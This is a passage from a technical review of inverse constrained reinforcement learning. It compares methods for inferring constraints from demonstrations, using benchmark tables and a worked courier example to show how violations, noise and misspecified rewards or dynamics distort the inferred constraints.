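|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged robot) | 0%; 3,478 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0%; 7,214 | 0%; 11,956 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 142 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14%; −19.1 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
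| Highway, minimum gap | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

No method was best everywhere. VICRL had the highest average reward in four of the seven tasks but broke the constraint in more than half of its Swimmer runs. On the highway, GACL had the lowest violation rates but also by far the lowest rewards, because its car often left the road.

A separate test on seven-by-seven grids compared the inferred constraints directly with the real ones. Most methods copied the demonstrators' behaviour well but inferred constraints that were very different from the real ones and usually too large. MECL and VICRL both include a term that discourages large constraints, but it had little effect. The demonstrators here also knew the constraints, so these methods can infer constraints that don't exist even from good demonstrations.

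To test the effect of violations, Liu and colleagues made the demonstrators take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this proportion rose, the trained agents broke the constraint more often and earned less feasible reward. GACL and BC2L were the least robust and MECL the most, although MECL's performance also fell sharply at 80%. Liu and colleagues conclude that designing a method that copes with violations remains an open problem.

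MECL's robustness shows that some methods can learn even when many trajectories contain a violation, which is impossible under Scobee and Sastry's strict likelihood. But a single bad step makes a whole trajectory count as violating, so most steps may have respected the constraint even when 80% of trajectories violated it. The violations were also random, whereas people who knowingly break a rule tend to do so where they gain from it. Compliance in those places would have been the strongest evidence for the rule.

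Another test added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally tolerated this noise until it reached the highest of three levels, 0.1. At lower levels, MECL and BC2L sometimes broke the constraint less often than without noise, because the noise led them to infer stricter constraints. A lower violation rate in a noisy environment therefore doesn't show that a method has inferred the constraint more accurately.

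### Newer methods for imperfect data

Measurement noise causes a related problem when the observer knows the constraints and wants to infer the objective. Suppose a driver would like to go faster but stays at the speed limit of 100 km/h. If the sensor reads 99, the driver seems to prefer that speed, because the limit doesn't appear to be restricting them. If it reads 101, the driver seems to have broken the limit. Some methods from control engineering rely on knowing exactly which limits are restricting the demonstrator, so either reading can lead to a wrong inference.

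*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) replaces strict limits with penalty functions, which makes the estimate less sensitive to such mistakes. In simulations of three systems, this method outperformed traditional ways of relaxing the limits when the demonstrations were noisy. This supports using a gradual penalty to handle sensor noise, but doesn't show that the method could discover an unknown constraint.

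*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses learners that are too cautious. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, values each action by both its expected reward and the estimated safety of the states involved. It can therefore give some weight to high-reward behaviour that might be unsafe, instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. The paper reports favourable comparisons with existing constraint-inference methods on difficult benchmark tasks. However, SafeQIL assumes that the demonstrations are safe, so it does not address demonstrations that violate the constraints.

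### Recorded human driving

Liu and colleagues used an artificial driver as the demonstrator in their highway task, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the human drivers in traffic recordings were following. They trained it to respect a speed limit of 40 m/s or a gap of at least 20 metres. The surrounding traffic came from HighD, a set of recordings of German motorways.

The researchers chose these limits partly because an agent could learn to drive within them. The two-second rule would require a gap of 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings, about 30 m/s. When they tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, even an agent that knew the constraint drove poorly and often left the road to keep its distance. A speed limit of 35 m/s also didn't work, because in many scenarios the car was already going faster at the start.

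Gaurav and colleagues also used HighD, and inferred costs for different combinations of speed and distance from the car in front. They judged the results by whether combinations in the demonstrations received low costs, and their method did better than two others. This check can reveal invented constraints but not missing ones, since a method that permitted everything would pass.

A driver who seems to break a constraint may instead be following a more complicated one. Liu and colleagues' survey of the field describes cars merging onto a motorway, where a short gap can be safe in slow, dense traffic but not at high speed in bad weather. An observer who looks for a single minimum gap will treat the short gaps as violations. A noise model would then classify them as mistakes, although they are evidence that the safe distance depends on the conditions.

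## Inferring constraints with the wrong reward or dynamics

Constraint inference relies on predicting what demonstrators would have done without the constraint. If the assumed reward or dynamics are wrong, a place that people merely dislike or find hard to reach can look forbidden.

Suppose couriers are allowed to cross a courtyard but do so on only 2% of trips because they dislike the noise there. An observer who doesn't know about the noise expects them to cross on 30% of trips if there is no ban. After seeing ten trips that all avoid the courtyard, the observer calculates that the evidence favours a ban by about 35 to 1, when the correct ratio is only 1.2 to 1. This error is likely, because the couriers have an 82% chance of avoiding the courtyard on all ten trips.

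A few crossings may not correct the mistake. An observer who assumes that 5% of couriers ignore bans, as in the earlier noise model, expects crossings on 1.5% of trips under a ban. If couriers cross twice in 100 trips, this observer will favour a ban by more than 800 billion to 1. The noise model therefore allows an observer to keep inferring a ban after a few crossings, even when the ban doesn't exist.

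Underestimating how often couriers would cross if allowed makes a real ban harder to detect. Suppose they would cross on 30% of trips, but the observer believes they would cross on only 2%. Ten trips without a crossing should favor a ban by 35 to 1, but the observer calculates odds of only 1.2 to 1.

### How errors in the reward end up in the constraint

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes ICRL as three nested problems. The innermost is to find the best policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost function and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The middle one is to set $\lambda$ so that the policy stays within the budget, and the outermost is to adjust $c$ until the policy resembles the demonstrations.

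Behaviour depends only on the combination $r - \lambda c$. If the true values are $r^*$, $\lambda^*$ and $c^*$ and the observer assumes the reward $\hat r$, one way to reproduce the demonstrations is therefore to infer

$$\hat\lambda \hat c = \lambda^* c^* + (\hat r - r^*).$$

If the observer overestimates the reward of going somewhere, it infers a penalty of the same size for going there. With $\beta = 1$, a dislike of about 3.04 lowers the couriers' crossing rate from 30% to 2%, so an observer that doesn't know about the dislike infers a penalty of about 3.04 for crossing a courtyard that nobody has restricted. If couriers like the courtyard more than the observer thinks, the observer underestimates any real constraint on crossing it.

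The same equation also applies to constrained inverse reinforcement learning, which instead takes the constraints as given and infers the reward. Liu and colleagues place Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) in this category and note that that work doesn't address how to infer the constraints. If the given constraints are incomplete, the demonstrator will seem to dislike whatever the missing ones forbid.

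### Solving for the reward and the limit together

Control engineers often infer constraints from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution to a smooth constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose a courier's reward for riding at speed $v$ is $-(v-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is her favourite speed, and she may be subject to a speed limit $L$. The conditions are then

$$2(\theta - v) = \lambda, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad v \le L, \qquad \lambda(v - L) = 0.$$

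The left side of the first equation is how quickly her reward would rise if she rode faster, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the limit holds her back. If she rides at 15 km/h and the observer assumes that her favourite speed is 20, $\lambda$ is 10, so the observer concludes that the limit is active and equal to 15. If her favourite speed is really 15, her riding gives no evidence for that limit.

An observer who assumes a favourite speed of 12 would need a $\lambda$ of −6, which the conditions don't allow, so this observer learns that something in the model is wrong. An observer therefore mistakes an error in the reward for a speed limit only if the error makes the courier look more restrained than she is.

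In 2020, Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson used KKT conditions to infer constraints from locally optimal demonstrations with an uncertain cost function, which is control engineering's counterpart of a reward. A demonstration is locally optimal if no small permitted change would improve it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) explain in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that a solver can treat the search for constraints as a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables indicate whether the constraint is active at each step. For some constraints with few unknown parameters, the solver can find an exact solution efficiently.

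Treating the favourite speed as unknown only helps if the demonstrations vary. A courier who always rides at 15 km/h may be obeying a limit or riding as she likes. Suppose the observer knows that an urgent delivery raises her favourite speed by 3 km/h and a very urgent one by 6, and sees her ride at 13 km/h on an ordinary delivery, 15 on an urgent one and 15 on a very urgent one. The limit can't be below 15, so nothing held her back on the first trip, and her favourite speed is 13. She wanted to ride at 16 and 19 on the other two trips but rode at 15 both times, so the limit is 15 km/h.

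The demonstrator must also be close to optimal, since needless caution still makes the inferred limit too strict.

The observer can look for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying the conditions, without requiring them to hold exactly. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) does this for systems with known linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost and constraints with straight boundaries. Its algorithm alternates between solving for the multipliers ($\lambda$ in the example) with the constraint fixed and solving for the constraint with the multipliers fixed. It adds further constraints one at a time as long as each improves the fit enough. The alternating steps converge, but not necessarily to the true constraint.

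Papadimitriou and Li report that, in simulations, the method tolerates measurement noise and suboptimal demonstrations and infers less restrictive constraints than a recent alternative with comparable safety. But the method takes the cost as known, so this robustness doesn't extend to a wrong reward.

### Using several tasks, or no reward at all

The same constraint often applies to many tasks, even though people want something different in each. Kim and colleagues proposed learning such shared constraints in 2023, and Liu and colleagues took the three-level description of ICRL in their survey from Kim and colleagues' work.

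Pooling tasks helps if the error in the reward differs between tasks. Suppose the courtyard has stairs that the observer doesn't know about. Without a ban, couriers with heavy parcels would cross on 2% of trips and couriers with letters on 30%, but the observer expects 30% from both. There is then an 82% chance that ten parcel trips all avoid the courtyard, but only a 3% chance that ten letter trips do, so the letter couriers will almost certainly show that crossing is allowed. But if all couriers dislike the noise, the error is the same in every task, and pooling only makes the observer more confident in the false ban.

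The observer can avoid the problem by inferring the constraint without a reward. A policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. So if two policies each satisfy a soft constraint, an agent that flips a coin at the start of each trip to choose between them also satisfies it. The same is true of any other mixture of such policies, and of any policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does.

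For example, suppose one courier crosses the courtyard on 10% of trips and never uses the towpath, while another uses the towpath on 20% of trips and never crosses the courtyard. If both respect all the constraints, an agent can safely cross the courtyard on 5% of trips and use the towpath on 10%. It can't conclude that crossing on 10% and using the towpath on 20% is safe, because a constraint might limit the two together.

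This approach treats unfamiliar behaviour as unproven rather than forbidden. If the demonstrators are inefficient or too cautious, the agent has fewer options, but all are still safe. A demonstrator who breaks the constraint does more damage, even if many others respect it. If one courier in ten crosses too often, an agent that gains from crossing can copy that courier.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the true frequency of each demonstrator's behavior. A courier who crosses on 10% of trips has a 35% chance of making ten trips without crossing, so a short record can make a policy look safer than it is.

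### Learning from what demonstrators passed up

CF-KKT, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the reward to generate examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. It relies on the demonstrator being optimal and the observer knowing the reward. Any alternative that would have earned more reward must then break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

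To judge an alternative that lasts only $H$ steps, the observer also has to account for what comes afterwards. The score of an alternative is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H),$$

where $V^*(s_H)$ is the best return the demonstrator could still earn from the final state without breaking the constraint. If this score is higher than the demonstrator's own, the alternative must have broken the constraint somewhere in its $H$ steps. The algorithm applies this idea approximately:

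1. Learn the dynamics and an estimate of $V^*$ from the demonstrations.
2. Take short stretches of the demonstrations, randomly change the actions, and simulate the results with the learned dynamics.
3. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the original actions.
4. Train a neural network to assign these alternatives a positive cost, while making the demonstrations satisfy a simplified version of the KKT conditions.

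The argument fails if the reward is wrong. An observer who doesn't know about the noise will score a trip across the courtyard too highly and label it forbidden. The argument also fails if the demonstrator is suboptimal. If a courier has never noticed a quicker, legal alley, the observer will conclude that the alley is forbidden.

With the correct reward and expert demonstrators, the labels were quite accurate. On five simulated robots, at least 92% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation. Zhang and colleagues then trained agents to respect the learned constraints. These CF-KKT agents spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than agents that used ICSDICE, an earlier method whose training data can include violations.

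Both parts of the training were necessary. A network trained only on the alternatives ruled out every transition in a separate test set, while one trained only on the KKT conditions was too permissive for four of the five robots.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true reward with a neural network approximation. One version learned to match only the reward's values, while another also matched its slopes, meaning how quickly the reward changes with the state and action. The table shows the average number of constraint-violating steps in a 1,000-step run.

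| Robot and constraint | True reward | Learned values | Learned values and slopes | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 87.5 |
| Ant, joint speed | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 82.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 | 110.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 | 170.1 |

Matching only the values led to two to six times as many violations as using the true reward, and to more violations than ICSDICE in two of the five tasks. The KKT conditions depend on slopes, which can be badly wrong even if the values are nearly right. In the cycling example, a ripple in the learned reward that is 0.01 high and repeats 100 times per km/h would change the slope by up to 6.3, compared with a true slope of 10.

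Matching the slopes helped with all five robots, but it requires the true slopes, which an observer who doesn't know the reward can't know. Both versions approximated the correct reward, so neither shows what would happen if the observer misunderstood what the demonstrators wanted. Zhang and colleagues also didn't vary how close to optimal the demonstrators were.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues gives a hint. They inferred one unknown number in each of four constraints, using one demonstration and learned dynamics. The method recovered the size of a quadcopter's obstacle exactly and put Half-Cheetah's position limit at −2.98 instead of −3. For the ant, whose true limit was also −3, it inferred −2.05, which wrongly forbids almost a third of the distance between zero and the true limit. Zhang and colleagues note that the ant's demonstrations also satisfied the KKT conditions less well,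 as we would expect if the demonstrator was further from optimal.

### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

Wrong dynamics also distort predictions of what demonstrators would do without a constraint. Suppose the observer's simulator has no ice, so it predicts that 30% of couriers would take the towpath, but the real path is icy and only 2% would. The observer will infer a ban on the towpath, and an agent that obeys the ban will avoid the path even in summer.

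Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the form of the constraint is known, a small change in the parameters of the learned dynamics changes the inferred constraint by at most a constant times that amount, plus a much smaller term. The theorem requires the solution to be well behaved and applies only within a neighbourhood of unknown size, and the constant may be large. Because the theorem compares two parameter settings of the same neural network, it bounds the error from wrong dynamics only if a setting near the learned one reproduces the real dynamics.

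Other people can be part of the dynamics too. When two couriers meet on a narrow path, each may swerve because of what the other is about to do. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2025) models such demonstrators as players in a game who respond to each other. In its experiments, which included collision avoidance, a method designed for a single demonstrator failed to recover the constraints accurately.

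A separate problem arises when the agent acts in a different environment from the one it trained in. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that this mismatch can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe behaviour. Its algorithm, AR-ICRL, represents the mismatch as an opponent, much like the one in Viano and colleagues' method for inferring rewards. The agent learns a policy that copes with the opponent's interference, and the algorithm then adjusts the constraint to bring the agent's behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

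Adding an opponent to the simulator can change which constraint best explains the demonstrations. Suppose couriers ride two metres from a canal because of wind gusts that the simulator leaves out. Without an opponent, the simulated agent has no reason to leave such a gap, so an observer infers that the two-metre strip is forbidden. If an opponent occasionally pushes the agent sideways, the agent keeps its distance to avoid being pushed into the canal, and a ban on the canal alone explains the gap. If the opponent pushes too hard, however, the simulated agent will keep five metres away, and the observer will underestimate how worried the couriers are about the canal.

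The paper reports that AR-ICRL works in both discrete and continuous tasks, and the method allows for demonstrators who are either strictly optimal or partly random. However, its guarantee of caution holds only to the extent that the opponent resembles the real mismatch.

Even with the right constraint, the agent may break it under unfamiliar dynamics. Suppose the constraint allows falls into the canal on at most 2% of trips. In the simulator, riding beside the water leads to a fall on 1% of trips, so the agent rides there, but on the real path it leads to a fall on 5%. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, address this by training a policy to satisfy the constraint across a range of possible dynamics. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) offers two objectives, one that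 makes only the constraint robust to changed dynamics and one that also makes the reward robust. These methods take the constraint as known, so they would also enforce a ban that was inferred by mistake.

### Whether constraints transfer better than penalties

An observer can transfer what it has learned to a new environment as either a constraint or a penalty on the reward. In Liu and colleagues' earlier example of two paths, the constraint worked better because it still held in the new environment, while the penalty was too small to matter.

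A penalty's size reflects conditions in the original environment, which is a problem when those conditions change. Suppose couriers would cross the courtyard on 30% of trips without a constraint, but a soft constraint limits them to 5%. With $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 2.10 has the same effect. Roadworks then lower the reward for taking the street by 2. Without a constraint, couriers would now cross on 76% of trips. An agent with the penalty crosses on 28%, while one with the constraint stays at 5%. Matching that 5% would now take a penalty of 4.10.

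Penalties are easier to learn than constraints, however. Liu and colleagues describe training with ordinary IRL as more stable, and *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that correcting the reward takes fewer samples than inferring a constraint. But it also finds that the corrected reward may not keep an agent safe in a new environment, and that transferring the constraint reduces this problem. An observer could learn a penalty first and convert it into a constraint later, but this requires finding the penalty weight $\lambda$, which is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

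It is also right to transfer a penalty if the demonstrators were never under a constraint. If couriers avoid the courtyard only because they dislike it, and that dislike is equivalent to a penalty of 2.10, they would cross it on 28% of trips during the roadworks. An agent limited to crossing on 5% of trips would serve them badly.

Even a real constraint may not transfer if the dynamics change. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that these methods tend to forbid states from which failure is unavoidable, and those states depend on the dynamics. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, while a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40. The car's learned constraint would therefore allow the lorry to be 30 metres from a wall at that speed, when it can no longer stop in time. To transfer the constraint correctly, the observer would have to work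 out that the rule is to avoid hitting the wall, then calculate a new stopping distance for the lorry.

A constraint is therefore the better choice if the demonstrators were obeying a real limit, the limit still applies, and the observer has distinguished the failure from the states that lead to it. If the observer can't tell whether the demonstrators were obeying a limit or avoiding something they disliked, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Treating a dislike as a limit gives up reward unnecessarily, but treating a limit as a dislike can be unsafe.

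Demonstrations from the second environment can often distinguish the limit from the dislike. If couriers cross once in 20 trips during the roadworks, that record is about 35 times as likely under the 5% limit as under the 2.10 dislike, provided the observer is right about how much worse the roadworks make the street.

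## Keeping and using uncertainty about constraints

An agent may do best to respect a constraint that probably doesn't exist, because missing a real constraint can cause harm, while following a nonexistent one usually only reduces its reward.

Suppose a delivery robot gains €1 by taking a short cut through a courtyard, but causes €50 of damage if the courtyard is off limits. It should take the short cut only if the probability of a ban is below about 2%. An observer starts with a 10% probability of a ban and expects unconstrained couriers to cross on 30% of trips. After the observer sees five trips that avoid the courtyard, the probability rises to 40%. A ban is still less likely than no ban, but a robot that assumed there was no ban would lose about €19 per crossing on average.

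Limits on quantities work the same way. Suppose an observer's estimate of the shortest safe gap between two cars is normally distributed with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. If each metre too short is nine times as bad as each metre too long, the best choice is the gap with a 90% chance of being long enough, which is 23.8 metres. If more data halve the standard deviation, the best gap falls to 21.9 metres.

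Excessive strictness isn't always harmless, though, as in Liu and colleagues' highway tests, where cars left the road to keep a large gap.

### A posterior over forbidden places

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced BICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints. Its inputs are demonstrations and a known reward. As Liu and colleagues describe it in their survey, the algorithm proposes a set of forbidden states $C$ and a penalty $\lambda$ for entering them. It then computes the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy for that proposal and scores the proposal by how well the policy predicts the demonstrations:

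$$P(D \mid C,\lambda) \propto \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \exp\big(Q_{C,\lambda}(s,a) - V_{C,\lambda}(s)\big).$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ are the soft values of the action and the state. The algorithm samples proposals by Markov chain Monte Carlo, as PolicyWalk does for rewards. The observer can then pick the most probable set or count how often each state is forbidden in the sample.

Because the likelihood is a product over single steps, BICRL can learn from fragments of trajectories. The sample also preserves correlations between places. If couriers avoid a route that runs through a courtyard and then an alley, some sampled sets will forbid the courtyard and others the alley. An agent that respects every sampled set will avoid the whole route, even if neither place on its own is likely to be forbidden.

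The number of possible constraint sets doubles with each added state, so a map with 100 squares has about $10^{30}$ of them. A hierarchical version of BICRL infers constraints in smaller areas and then combines them. Extending BICRL to continuous spaces is still an open problem, according to the survey.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, leads to safer policies and can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. To tolerate violations, a model must use a finite penalty, which makes entering a forbidden state unlikely rather than impossible. The survey's formula instead multiplies $\lambda$ by the logarithm of zero. The resulting infinite penalty would rule out any constraint that even one demonstration violated, as in Scobee and Sastry's model.

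The survey also describes each run as using the previous run's posterior as its prior. This is correct if each run receives new demonstrations. If the second run reuses the old ones, ten clean trips that favour a ban by 35 to 1 will seem to favour it by about 1,250 to 1.

### A distribution over what is permitted

VICRL, the variational method from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, extends the Bayesian approach to continuous spaces. It gives each state and action a feasibility $\phi$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully permitted. A neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over $\phi$, which represents the uncertainty about its value. The same mean can come with different levels of uncertainty. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are about 0.09 and 0.03.

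Training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid \phi)\big] - D\big(q(\phi) \,\|\, p(\phi)\big).$$

The first term rewards constraints that explain the demonstrations. The second penalises departures from the prior $p$, which discourages overly broad constraints and regulates how uncertain the distribution is. But each state and action has its own distribution, so VICRL can't easily represent the knowledge that either the courtyard or the alley is forbidden.

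Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's performance partly to requiring the agent to satisfy all the sampled constraints, but Subramanian and colleagues describe VICRL as returning the average constraint. These rules can lead to different behavior. Suppose a courtyard's feasibility is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, and the cost of crossing is 1 minus its feasibility. The average cost is 0.4, so an agent using the average constraint can cross within a budget of 0.5. An agent that has to satisfy both possibilities can't cross, because the cost could be 0.8.

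In the benchmark, MECL was more robust to violations in the demonstrations than VICRL, even though MECL uses a single estimate and VICRL keeps a distribution over constraints. VICRL's likelihood also treats demonstrators' actions as evidence of what is allowed, so repeated violations can lead it to assign a high probability to a forbidden action being permitted.

### Random environments and unfamiliar behaviour

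*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and can't be removed with more demonstrations, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Its method, UAICRL, takes demonstrations, a known reward and access to the environment, and returns a cost function and a policy.

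To deal with randomness, UAICRL learns the distribution of the agent's total cost instead of only its average. It can then limit the cost's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Suppose riding beside a canal leads to a fall on 1% of trips, each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.02. The average cost is 0.01, so an ordinary soft constraint permits the ride. The average over the worst quarter of trips is 0.04, so a CVaR constraint on that quarter forbids it.

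This also affects the inferred constraint, because a risk-averse agent, like one trained against an opponent, keeps its distance from the canal anyway. A ban on the canal alone may therefore explain why careful couriers keep their distance too.

To measure epistemic uncertainty, UAICRL compares several versions of its constraint network, produced by randomly switching off some of its units. For an unfamiliar trajectory, the uncertainty is approximately

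$$H\big[\bar p\,\big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m\big],$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that version $m$ gives to the trajectory being permitted, $\bar p$ is their average and $H$ is entropy. If every version gives 50%, the result is zero because they agree. If half give 1% and half 99%, the average is still 50% but the result is about 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69.

UAICRL tries to reduce this uncertainty by generating extra data. It trains one model on the demonstrators' trajectories and another on the agent's, and rewards each for ending where a recorded trajectory ended. It labels trajectories from the first model as permitted and those from the second as not permitted, then retrains the constraint network on the larger dataset. On a grid, the extra trajectories helped remove unnecessary constraints.

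However, generated trajectories add no new observations of the demonstrators. A generated route to the right address could pass through a forbidden courtyard and still be labeled "permitted". Zhang and colleagues' CF-KKT, which labels only higher-reward alternatives as forbidden, has a clearer basis for its labels if the reward is correct.

Xu and Liu tested UAICRL on three gridworlds where 1% of moves were random. The table gives the violation rate, followed by the feasible reward.

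| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC2L | 33%; 0.45 | 19%; 0.72 | 58%; 0.13 |
| MECL | 53%; 0.24 | 33%; 0.53 | 63%; 0.03 |
| VICRL | 35%; 0.54 | 33%; 0.31 | 45%; 0.05 |
| UAICRL | 13%; 0.65 | 9%; 0.68 | 34%; 0.36 |

UAICRL had the lowest violation rate on all three grids and the highest reward on two. But when only 0.1% of moves were random, it broke the constraint in 38% of runs on the third grid. A 20-step path would contain a random move about 2% of the time, so most of those violations must have had another cause.

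UAICRL also generally did better than the other methods on five simulated robots and the highway task with a speed limit. Versions without the CVaR constraint or without the extra data still beat the older methods on most of the robots, which suggests both parts help.

The main experiments varied the noise in the environment, but not the share of demonstrations that broke the constraint or the accuracy of the assumed reward. Xu and Liu acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis. They suggest adding robust optimisation, which *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* uses to handle wrong dynamics.

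### Requesting a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CA-ICRL, a method that infers a constraint from demonstrations, a known reward and a confidence level the user chooses, such as 90%. It aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the real one with that probability, and no stricter than necessary.

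They define a trajectory's feasibility as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy that earns as much as possible under the current constraint.
2. Compare trajectories with every demonstration, using a neural network that adds fractional counts for and against their being permitted. Adjust the network so that the resulting constraint explains the demonstrations better.
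3. Turn each trajectory's counts into a Beta distribution and take a low percentile as its feasibility. For 90% confidence, this is the tenth percentile.

Suppose a trajectory closely matches nine demonstrations and there is no evidence against it. Its distribution is Beta(10, 1), with a mean of 0.91 and a tenth percentile of 0.79. With 99 matching demonstrations, the tenth percentile rises to 0.98. More matching demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

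The user can also specify how much reward the policy must earn. If the policy falls short, CA-ICRL reports that there are too few demonstrations, and the user collects more and repeats the inference. More demonstrations help if the policy fell short because it was too cautious, but not if the real constraint makes the required reward impossible or the policy was trained badly.

At 80% confidence, the violation rate on a simulated walking robot fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 also increased the number of demonstrations needed. In separate tests at 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for all five robots except the pendulum, which was difficult for every method.

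Subramanian and colleagues treat these rates as evidence that the method delivers the requested confidence, but violation rates don't measure that confidence. The confidence level is the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, meaning at least as strict as the real one, while the violation rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent breaks the real constraint. An agent whose inferred constraint is too loose could still rarely break the real one, and an agent with a correct constraint could fail to obey it. To test the confidence level directly, researchers would have to infer constraints from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how many were strict enough.

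They also measured calibration, using 250 permitted and 250 forbidden trajectories for each robot. CA-ICRL's feasibility scores matched these labels better than VICRL's for four robots and about as well for the fifth. This is evidence that the scores are informative, but it doesn't test the confidence level either.

Another reason for a direct test is that training adjusts the percentile itself to fit the demonstrations. A fully flexible network could therefore produce the same percentile, and so the same constraint, whatever confidence level the user requested. CA-ICRL limits this flexibility by making the counts depend on the number of demonstrations. In practice, the requested confidence level did affect behaviour, but the exact percentage depends on both the network's design and the data.

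### When violations or a wrong reward mislead the observer

Subramanian and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are infallible and the reward is known. They list both as limitations and state that a policy trained with CA-ICRL is not guaranteed to obey the real constraint.

When demonstrations contain violations, the method can judge a forbidden action feasible even at a high confidence level. Suppose a courtyard is off limits but couriers cross it on 5 of 100 recorded trips, and the network counts only those five as similar to a new crossing. The tenth percentile of the crossing's feasibility is then 0.68. With 50 crossings in 1,000 trips, it rises to 0.96, and requesting 99% confidence instead of 90% lowers the value only to 0.91. The method treats every violation as permitted behaviour, so extra demonstrations make the error worse. A posterior over rewards can become more confident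 in a wrong answer for the same reason.

A wrong reward threatens the guarantee mainly when the observer underestimates how much couriers would gain by crossing. The inferred constraint then tends to be too loose, and the confidence level no longer protects the agent. If the observer overestimates the gain, the inferred constraint may still be at least as strict as the real one.

An observer can allow for this by keeping several possible rewards. Suppose unconstrained couriers would cross on either 30% or 2% of trips, and the observer considers these equally likely. Ten trips without a crossing then favour a ban by only 2.4 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 if the observer is certain of the 30% rate. After 100 such trips, the uncertain observer's odds are 15 to 1. None of the four methods does this, since they all take the reward as known.

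### Collecting more informative data

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) study how an agent should explore to learn a constraint when it doesn't know the dynamics. They infer the set of all cost functions that explain the demonstrator's behaviour while forbidding no more than necessary, but they don't assign probabilities to these functions.

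As in CF-KKT, any action that would earn more than the demonstrator's own must be forbidden. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know where actions lead. If $c$ is a cost function in the true set, the estimated set contains some $\hat c$ for which

$$|c-\hat c| \le \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| + \big|A-\hat A\big|\,\zeta.$$

Here $P$ gives the dynamics, $V^c$ is the expected future cost and $A$ is how much more reward an action earns than the demonstrator's policy. A hat marks an estimate. The factor $\zeta$ can be as large as the maximum cost divided by the smallest nonzero $|A|$, so it can be large when an action would gain only a little reward. If an unused alley would earn a courier 0.01 more reward, an error of 0.01 in estimating that gain can change the alley's inferred cost by the whole possible range.

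One of their algorithms, BEAR, explores to shrink the upper limit on the total error. The other, PCSE, chooses exploration policies only from a set guaranteed to include the optimal one, so it spends less time on poor ones. Yue and colleagues prove limits on how much exploration both algorithms need, and report that PCSE did significantly better than other exploration strategies.

The analysis requires a known reward and an optimal demonstrator. For soft constraints, it also requires that the demonstrator always do the same thing in the same state. Exploration can show that the alley is quicker, but not why couriers avoid it. An agent exploring outside a simulator could also break the constraint before learning it.

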